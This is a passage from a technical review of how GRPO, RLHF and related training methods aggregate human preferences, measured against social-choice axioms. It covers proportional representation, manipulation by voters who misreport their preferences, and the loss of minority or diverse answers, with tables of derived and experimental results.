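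Whether GRPO favors the Condorcet winner depends more on the source of the reward than on group size. A reward model that ranks answers by Borda score can place another answer above the Condorcet winner, as in the five-voter election, and GRPO then favors that answer at any group size. Averaging users' scores can also place another answer first, as in the three-user example.

Another reason to care about the pairwise version is Brandl and Brandt's proof that, among rules that meet a few mild conditions, only maximal lotteries satisfy both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Composition-consistency strengthens cloning-consistency by requiring clones to divide their total probability as a vote among the clones alone would. GRPO with a pairwise judge approaches maximal lotteries only as β approaches zero.

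### Reward models that override everyone

An ideal reward model satisfies unanimity, but the shared parameters of a real one restrict the rankings it can produce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple example with three answers at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A reward proportional to position can rank them only in ascending or descending order of position, so it cannot produce the other four of the six possible rankings.

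Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied linear rewards in general. Each answer has a list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Each voter's preferences have the same form. The paper proves that fitting such a reward with any of the usual convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry one, can violate unanimity. It can also violate pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and a linear reward can produce it, the fitted reward should produce it. (The proof contains a wrong parameter value, but Nasipuri and colleagues say that correcting it establishes the result.)

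In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure using a single voter and a limit on the total size of the reward's weights. Suppose answers *a*, *b* and *c* have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), and the voter weights the two features 0.5 and 1. The voter then values the answers at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and so prefers *c* to *b*. If the reward's weights must have length 1, the best Bradley–Terry fit is about (0.998, 0.055), which gives scores of 1.00, 0 and −0.09. The fit ranks *b* above *c* because it puts nearly all its limited weight on separating *a* from the other two answers, where the differences in value are about ten times as large as the difference between *b* and *c*. With several voters no explicit limit is necessary, because their disagreements penalise large weights in much the same way.

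Standard GRPO magnifies the small error in this example. If a prompt's only likely answers are *b* and *c*, GRPO with groups of two gives *b* a probability of 98%, compared with 91% under RLHF. If *c* is ten times closer to *b*, at (−0.01, 0.01), the fitted gap is about 0.01. RLHF then gives *b* 56%, while GRPO still gives it 98%. The published counterexamples use pairs of very similar answers, for which dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the error most.

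More flexible reward models don't remove the problem in the worst case. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and that unanimity can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer. Their counterexample for polynomials grows with the degree d, using d(d + 1) + 2 answers, or 112 for degree 10. The theorems don't show how often large reward models fail on ordinary data.

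Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the axiom matters even though thousands of annotators rarely agree unanimously, because the voters can also be a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. With these two principles as voters, a violation means that an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another earns the higher reward.

For linear rewards, training on the majority's choice for each pair restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choices can violate unanimity. Their own rule satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the answers that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. The rule assumes that each voter's own ranking is linear.

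Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training but change the data. If comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two answers in each comparison are the same distance apart, linear rewards satisfy unanimity under suitable assumptions, though majority consistency can still fail. Nasipuri and colleagues leave the data unchanged and add a correction to each answer's score, keeping the corrections as small as the axioms allow. The corrections can't extend to new answers, so they also train the linear part to violate fewer unanimous and majority preferences without them. On a real dataset that records each annotator's choices, the linear part had 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

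### Proportional representation and manipulation

A rule can satisfy unanimity and Condorcet consistency and still ignore 49% of its voters. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two axioms to prevent this. Population-proportional alignment requires the ratio of an answer's probability to the share of people who rank it first to stay above some positive number α. Population-bounded manipulability limits how much probability a group can win for its favourite by misreporting its preferences, and the limit depends on the group's size.

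RLHF and Nash learning without a penalty provably violate both axioms. Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and outputs that person's favourite, satisfies both perfectly. But no method can compute it from pairwise comparisons alone, because populations with different first choices can produce identical comparison data. No rule can satisfy both proportional alignment and Condorcet consistency, because giving the Condorcet winner probability 1 leaves none for other options that some people rank first.

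With a positive β, GRPO technically satisfies the proportionality axiom, because the reverse penalty sets a floor that keeps the ratio above zero. But that floor depends on the starting model, not on how many people want the answer.

A derivation shows when GRPO would be truly proportional. Suppose a share w of users prefers *a* to *b*, the starting model gives both equally often, and a random user judges each pair. The two-answer condition for groups of two gives *a* a final probability of w exactly when

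β = 2w(1 − w)

To give each answer a probability equal to the share of users who prefer it, the policy needs β = 0.48 when the majority is 60% and β = 0.18 when it is 90%. Developers use one β for all prompts, so the policy can't be proportional on both questions. With β = 0.48, it would give the answer that 90% of users prefer a probability of 78%.

Kim and colleagues also object that a tiny change in opinion can overturn the result. The next table shows the final probability of *a* under each method in their near-tied example, again with β = 0.04.

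| Method | 49.5% prefer *a* | 50.5% prefer *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, fitted reward model, G = 2 | 2% | 98% |
| Standard GRPO, fitted reward model, very large G | 0.04% | 99.96% |
| Standard GRPO, a random user judges each pair, G = 2 | 44% | 56% |
| Mean-only version, fitted reward model, very large G | 38% | 62% |
| RLHF | 38% | 62% |
| Nash learning | 47% | 53% |

When standard GRPO uses a fitted reward model, the outcome reverses if one person in a hundred changes sides. In RLHF, the penalty prevents this because the reward gap is small, but GRPO rescales the gap to full size.

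Lying about preferences can have an equally large effect. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, another 45% rank them Y, X, Z, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. X has the highest Borda score, but if the second group falsely reports Y, Z, X, then Y has the highest. Under GRPO with groups of two and a reward model fitted to these reports, the lie raises Y's probability from 1.3% to 97.4%, compared with a rise from 0 to 40% in a maximal lottery.

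Maximal lotteries do worse in another of their examples. Three groups make up 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3% of the population, each with a different favourite and evenly split between the other two answers. If everyone in the third group claims to prefer the second group's favourite to the first's, the probability of their own favourite rises from 0 to 94%. Under GRPO with a pairwise judge, groups of two answers and β = 0.04, the penalty limits the rise to six percentage points, from 32% to 38%.

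Kim and colleagues propose a rule that gives each answer a probability proportional to its worst head-to-head result. In the five-voter election, those results are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the probabilities match the first-choice shares exactly. In the example with X, Y and Z, the lie raises Y's probability only from 36% to 45%, which is Y's true share of first choices.

Proportionality lowers average approval. Using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, Kim and colleagues measured how often people preferred each method's choice to a random film. The figure was 77.8% for RLHF, 77.1% for Nash learning and 59.9% for the proportional rule. But RLHF and Nash learning each gave no probability to some people's favourite film, while the proportional rule gave every film a probability of at least 49% of its share of first choices. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and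 invented preferences among ten colours, the win rate over the original model was 61.6% with the proportional rule and 85.7% with DPO. The lowest ratio of a colour's probability to its share of first choices was 0.088 with the proportional rule and zero with DPO.

### The properties compared

The entries for standard GRPO and the mean-only version are derivations that assume users' own scores or comparisons supply the reward. When a fitted reward model supplies it instead, both methods share RLHF's failures on third answers, unanimity, paraphrases and Condorcet winners.

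| Property | GRPO, G = 2 | GRPO, large G | Mean-only version | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the scale and zero point of rewards | Yes | Yes | Zero point only | Zero point only | Yes, since it uses only comparisons |
| Keeps the order of a fixed reward, whatever other answers are present | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevents a third answer from reversing two others when users disagree | No | No | Yes, if users give scores | No | No |
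| Satisfies unanimity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a flexible enough reward model | Yes |
| Keeps a policy that two electorates would both choose | If one user scores each group | If one user scores each group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores exact paraphrases that add no starting probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approaches the Condorcet winner as β falls | With a pairwise judge | With a pairwise judge | With a pairwise judge | No | Yes |
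| Gives every group's favourite some probability and limits gains from lying | Only through the penalty | Only through the penalty | Only through the penalty | Only through the penalty | Only through the penalty |

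## Does training drive out minority answers?

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied, and reports of this loss can refer to three different things. A common wrong answer may displace a right one that the model seldom gives, several good answers may narrow to one, or the model may drop the views of a minority of people and repeat those of the majority. Only the third directly concerns minority users. In the first two, the voter is usually an answer checker, and training drives out answers that the model already rarely produced.

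### Right answers in the minority

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, sorts a model's errors by what it would take to remove them. The method uses four measurements:

- the pass rate at the ordinary sampling temperature of 1
- the pass rate at a temperature of 0.6, which makes the model favour its likelier tokens
- the accuracy of a majority vote among 16 answers
- the share of problems with at least one right answer among the 16, called pass@16

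The gaps between successive measurements, plus the problems still unsolved at the end, add up exactly to the error rate at temperature 1.

Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 150 steps, using 32 problems per step and groups of eight. The table gives the results on MATH-500.

| Errors | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| A lower temperature would remove them | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| A majority vote would remove them | 16.5% | 11.1% |
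| The right answer appears among the 16 but loses the vote | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| The right answer never appears among the 16 | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| All errors | 61.2% | 48.6% |

The whole gain came from the first two rows. A developer could have gotten much of it without training, by lowering the temperature or taking a vote.

Fan concludes from the third row that GRPO strengthens the most common answer even when it is wrong. The evidence is thin, because the row's rise of 1.2 points is a net change of six problems out of 500, in one run of one small model. Pass@16 stayed at 83.6%, so the rise equals the fall in majority-vote accuracy, from 68.0% to 66.8%. The fourth row gives no sign that right answers vanished overall, but pass@16 did fall from 56.7% to 53.7% on AMC 22–24, a harder set of competition problems.

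Concentration also doesn't explain every gain from GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 rose from 9.4% to 63.4% in 25 steps, mostly because the model no longer repeated problems instead of solving them. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 improved mainly by learning to answer before it reached the length limit.

### Why a common wrong answer could gain

Fan's theoretical argument treats the model's answers as a forecast. Write q(a) for the probability of final answer a, and a* for the right answer. The pass rate is q(a*), which can also be written as

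½ [2q(a*) − sum of q(a)²] + ½ [sum of q(a)²]

The first bracket is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning its average is highest when the forecast matches the true frequencies. The second part, which Fan calls the sharpening term, is half the probability that two independent answers agree, so it rises whenever probability concentrates on one answer, right or wrong.

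The identity alone doesn't show that GRPO helps wrong answers, because the two sums of squares cancel. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 15%, one wrong answer has 50% and seven other wrong answers have 5% each. The mean-only version gives the right answer an expected advantage of 0.85 and every wrong answer −0.15. If the model trained only on this question, the right answer would become more likely, although slowly with small groups, which often don't include it.

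The sharpening term matters when the model can't tell problems apart. Suppose all the problems in some class look the same to the model, but 70% have answer A and 30% have answer B. As in the earlier example of blunt and gentle replies, the average pass rate is highest when the model always answers A. The average Brier score, like the logarithm in that example, is highest when the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time.

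Fan argues that training drives out minority answers across a whole training set because problems share parameters. In five models, the right answer was in the minority on only 4.2% to 21.7% of the problems that had both right and wrong samples. Making the common answer more common therefore helps on most problems, and this tendency carries over to problems where the common answer is wrong.

Fan's proposed method, Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO), subtracts from each answer's reward the share of the group that gave the same answer, then phases out this deduction near the end of training. Training on a majority vote without correct answers does the opposite, since it keeps only the sharpening part. In a simulation where the model learned to concentrate faster than it learned to tell problems apart, 21% of the problems whose right answer was in the minority became practically unsolvable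 under GRPO, and none did under PSPO. Pass@16 was 86.6% under GRPO and 97.8% under PSPO. Fan has tested the method only in simulation.

### Several good answers, one survivor

As the stationary condition showed, GRPO without a penalty for leaving the starting model does not favor any particular split of probability among right answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains why training still tends to concentrate probability on just one.

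They consider a simple policy in which each answer has its own score, or logit, and a probability proportional to e raised to that score. Every right answer in a group has the same advantage, A⁺, and each time one appears, its logit rises by the same amount. An answer with a probability of 40% appears four times as often as one with 10%, so its logit rises four times as fast. For two right answers with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in log(π₁/π₂) at each step is

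η · A⁺ · G · (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the step size. The lead of the more common answer therefore grows, and it grows faster as the gap widens. An answer whose probability is far below 1/G seldom appears at all. At 0.5%, for instance, it is in about 4% of groups of eight.

Lochab and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three correct outputs started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one became dominant in all five runs. The entropy among correct outputs fell to about 16% of its maximum, roughly what it would be if one output had 96% of the correct probability and another had the rest. When the three started out equally likely, one still became dominant in every run, but which one varied by chance. It was the first output in three runs and each of the others in one.

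The result depends on how parameters turn into probabilities. In the simplified training used earlier for the electorate with three answers, each round multiplied an answer's probability by e raised to its expected advantage. Two equally good answers would have the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities would stay the same on average. A real language model follows neither rule exactly. Calling the loss irreversible, as Lochab and colleagues do, is also too strong, because a rare right answer still gets a positive advantage when it appears alongside a wrong one. Once every sampled answer is right, all groups tie and the rewards stop changing the policy, so the narrowing has to happen while the model still makes mistakes.

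Their remedy, UCPO, leaves the total advantage of a group's right answers unchanged but gives more of it to those to which the model assigns low probability. They trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems with β = 0 and groups of eight, and averaged the results over five tests.

| Model | One attempt, GRPO | One attempt, UCPO | Any of 64 attempts, GRPO | Any of 64 attempts, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
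| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Correct answers were also more varied with UCPO than with GRPO. The share of mathematical expressions that appeared in only one of a problem's correct solutions averaged 21.5% with UCPO and 18.2% with GRPO. The table compares only trained models, so it doesn't measure how much variety GRPO removed from the starting models. UCPO aims to make every correct answer equally likely. That suits proofs, but on a question of taste it would make an answer that 1% of people want as likely as one that half of people want.

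Lost variety can spread from one question to another. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted the different final answers that two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters gave to each mathematics question during GRPO training. They compared these with the same number of answers from the same models before GRPO training. The models being trained solved questions faster at first, but the original models eventually solved more.

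The trained models also gave fewer different answers to questions they had never solved. All the answers in a group for such a question get the same reward, so the rewards have no direct effect. If each question had its own parameters, the model would still answer these questions as it did before training. Song and colleagues conclude that becoming less varied on solved questions had made the model less varied on unsolved ones too. Their KL penalty does act on these groups, but it pulls the model towards its starting point, so it can't explain the loss of variety. The experiments covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether the effect extends to questions of opinion.

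### When variety is part of the reward

One way to preserve minority answers is to reward answers for being different. Song and colleagues tried penalizing answers that are repeated within a batch, and PSPO has a similar penalty. Such rewards are group-dependent, meaning that the reward for one answer depends on the others. Gao and colleagues prove that, with such rewards, subtracting the group mean changes the training objective.

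Write own(o) for the reward that answer o can expect, and ext(o) for the total reward that the other G − 1 answers can expect when o is in their group. To raise the group's total reward, training should favour an answer according to own(o) + ext(o). The mean-only version instead compares o with the average of the other rewards. If o raises those rewards, it raises its own standard of comparison. Apart from a constant factor, training favours o according to

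own(o) − ext(o)/(G − 1)

An answer's effect on its groupmates therefore has a weight of −1/(G − 1), when it should be +1. This problem doesn't arise with a fixed answer checker or reward model, because ext(o) is then the same for every answer and cancels out. When the reward depends on the group, an answer gains by lowering its groupmates' rewards. Gao and colleagues call this a zero-sum tournament, because whatever one answer gains relative to the group average, the others lose.

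The effect is clearest in groups of two. Suppose a model names a prime number twice, and each answer earns a bonus if the two differ. Both answers get the bonus if it says 7 and 23, and neither does if it says 23 twice. The two rewards are equal in either case, so both advantages are zero and the bonus has no effect. In larger groups of G answers, a bonus based on pairs keeps (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)) of its intended weight. This fraction is one third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight, and it is always below one half. Fan finds a matching bias in PSPO, where subtracting the group mean restores 1/(G − 1) of the sharpening term that the method was meant to remove.

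A developer can sometimes compensate by multiplying the bonus by 3 in groups of four or by 7/3 in groups of eight. This can't work in groups of two, or in groups of any size when the reward multiplies an answer's quality by its distance from the others, which is a common design.

Gao and colleagues propose a correction, Team-GRPO, that credits each answer with G times the change it makes to the group's mean reward. When the reward depends on pairs of answers, the program can compute this from comparisons it has already made. In groups of two, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the program estimates the missing baseline from the other answer and the rest of the batch.

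They compared the two methods on NoveltyBench, a test that counts how many of ten answers to an open-ended prompt are really different. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 150 steps, using quality times distance as the reward.

| Model | Different answers out of ten | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 2 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
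| Team-GRPO, G = 8 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

Halving the weight on variety in groups of two raised GRPO's count from 2.65 to 3.19. The larger weight had hurt because, in a pair, the distance between the answers only magnifies the difference in their quality. Asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO model gave 23 in seven of ten answers, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes.

Competition among the answers in a group is a defect only if the developer cares about the group as a whole. When a pairwise judge awards wins within a group, each win for one answer is a loss for another, so the total is fixed and training to raise it would have no signal. With such a judge, the entire signal comes from comparing each answer with the others in its group, and this comparison moves GRPO towards the Condorcet winner or a maximal lottery.

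### Matching the spread of human opinion

Gao and colleagues also tested a reward meant to make a model reproduce the range of opinion in a population. If a share t(o) of people chose answer o in a survey, the reward for o is

2t(o) − (share of the other answers in the group that are also o)

The people surveyed are the voters and the answer options are the candidates. Here a minority answer is also the answer of a minority of users, since the target for each option is the share of people who chose it. The group's expected reward is highest when the policy gives each option exactly that share.

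GRPO ends somewhere else. By the identity above, the mean-only version stops changing the policy when

2t(o) − π(o) · (G − 2)/(G − 1)

is equal for all the options the policy still gives. Solving this for a question with two options gives the minority option's final probability.

| Group size | 40% of people chose it | 30% chose it | 20% chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, G = 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
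| GRPO, G = 4 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 27% | 3% | 0% |
| GRPO, very large G | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Team-GRPO, any G | 40% | 30% | 20% |

With two options, a view held by a quarter of the population or less disappears at every group size, even though the reward was designed to preserve it.

The experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The prompt asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly selected adult from a named country. Like the prompts in P-GRPO, it specified whose preferences mattered, so the model didn't have to give every population the same answer. Training lasted 200 steps, with 256 sampled answers per step. The test used 510 questions that were not in the training data.

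Error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the survey's. On a question that splits people 60/40, a model that always gave the majority's answer would have an error of 0.32. The untrained model had an average error of 0.197.

| Method | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, mean-only version | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

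In groups of two, GRPO collapsed within 50 steps. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's answers were the same. In larger groups, GRPO's error was slightly below the untrained model's, so the paper's summary that GRPO ends further from human opinion than the untrained model holds only for groups of two. But even in larger groups, GRPO had more than twice the error of Team-GRPO. REINFORCE with a baseline that doesn't depend on the group had an error of 0.131. It ignores an answer's effect on the other answers in its group, so GRPO's error above 0.131 in groups of two comes from counting that effect with the wrong sign.

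Dividing by the standard deviation didn't help. The error was 0.508 in groups of two and 0.207 in groups of four. The theory also predicted how concentrated each trained model would become, with a correlation of 0.995 across 13 configurations.

This is strong evidence that the group mean can turn a reward for representing everyone into training for the majority's answer. It applies only to rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, and the experiments used no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Such a penalty would keep the probability of losing answers at or above the small floor derived earlier. Most GRPO training uses a checker or reward model that scores each answer separately, and the identity gives no reason to expect this kind of collapse there.

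### How much is peculiar to GRPO

Ordinary rewards can favour the majority just as strongly, whatever the training method. In the example of blunt and gentle replies, the mean-only version ended with the majority's reply every time. The reward in that example wasn't group-dependent, so without a penalty, REINFORCE and Team-GRPO would have the same target policy.

RLHF has a similar tendency even with a penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive its size from the Bradley–Terry model. If a share p of people prefer one answer to another, the fitted reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). RLHF multiplies the starting odds by the exponential of this gap divided by β, which equals

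(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 in the population become odds of about a million to 1 in the model. A view held by 20% of people then appears about once in a million answers.

The table compares this with GRPO, using Vojnovic and Yun's stationary formulas. Each entry is the final probability of the majority's answer when β = 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often.

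| Method | 51% prefer it | 60% prefer it | 80% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 60% | 98% | 99.9999% |
| Standard GRPO, fitted reward model, G = 2 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Standard GRPO, fitted reward model, very large G | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Standard GRPO, a random user judges each pair, G = 2 | 55% | 81% | 92% |

Every method over-represents the majority. With a fitted reward model and groups of two, GRPO over-represents it more than RLHF does when the majority is smaller than about 57%, and less when it is larger. Only standard GRPO treats a bare majority like an overwhelming one, as in the earlier near-tied example. RLHF favors large majorities more strongly because it uses the direct penalty. If β is zero, the target of all these methods is to give the majority's answer every time.

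Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. That can mislead, since removing the penalty would make matters worse. Their more precise point is that one number, β, does two jobs. The direct KL penalty rewards variety and also rewards staying close to the starting model, and a β small enough to let the model learn leaves very little weight on variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety its own weight, α. The resulting policy is proportional to

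π_ref^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

If α = 1 and the starting model gives the answers equal probability, the trained model gives each answer a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it.

They tested a version based on DPO by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on a collection of human preferences. Values of α between β and 1 worked best, and answer quality fell as α became large. One explanation they offer is that the data is noisy. Raters disagreed 37% of the time, and the paper cites a view that much of this was random error. If so, favouring the majority corrects mistakes. If the raters really wanted different things, the same training removes a minority's preferences. The comparisons look identical in both cases, so a developer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the same people make the same choices again.

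### What happens to opinions at each training stage

A brief search found no study that surveys the opinions of an open-weight model immediately before and after GRPO. The closest evidence comes from developers who publish a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each stage of training.

Language models are usually trained first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on preferences, often with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models questions with one-word answers at each stage. Supervised fine-tuning did the most to make their answers resemble those of other models, and the two later stages changed little. When asked to pick a word, the largest of these models never said "serendipity" in 199 attempts before fine-tuning. It said it 14% of the time after fine-tuning, 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.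 These choices are arbitrary, though, and don't involve people's political or moral views.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines longer answers from the same two families. The habits that distinguish one model from another appeared during supervised fine-tuning. Later stages generally made answers more alike in meaning, but had mixed effects on wording, structure and formatting. Qiu and colleagues also cite Karouzos and colleagues (2026), who found that the stage at which diversity collapses depends on the training data and the sequence of methods.

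A test of stereotypes shows even less change. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tracked OLMo 2 1B's score on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model finds a stereotyped sentence more likely than a similar one without the stereotype. The score was 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. This is weak evidence about minority views, because a model's average level of stereotyping could stay the same while its range of opinions narrowed.

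Only one of the comparisons suggests a loss. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how people would split when labelling hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with conventional RLHF models built on the same base models. The reasoning models predicted the split better in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, but in only 18% on items where between a third and a half of annotators disagreed with the majority.

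These results don't isolate GRPO's effect either, because the smaller reasoning models learned by imitating R1's answers and never went through GRPO, and each comparison model had its own training. Predicting how people disagree is also different from giving varied answers, since a model could describe a dispute accurately and still take the majority's side whenever a user asks for its view.

A study that isolated the step would start from one checkpoint and train several copies on the same prompts with the same rewards. One copy would use standard GRPO, one the mean-only version, and one REINFORCE with a baseline from outside the group. Further runs would vary G and β. Separate runs with a mathematics checker and with a reward model fitted to human choices would show whether any change in opinions comes from learning about opinions or spreads from unrelated tasks. Public checkpoints make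 this feasible. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used them to trace a change in two models' judgments of authorship to supervised fine-tuning. It also lists OLMo 3 RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers would then ask every copy the same survey questions in several wordings and read the probability of each option directly. For each option, they would need the share of people who chose it and its probability in the starting model. If training mostly removed options that the starting model seldom gave, however popular they were with people, the model's minority answers would be at risk. If it removed options that few people chose, even when the starting model gave them often, minority users would lose out.
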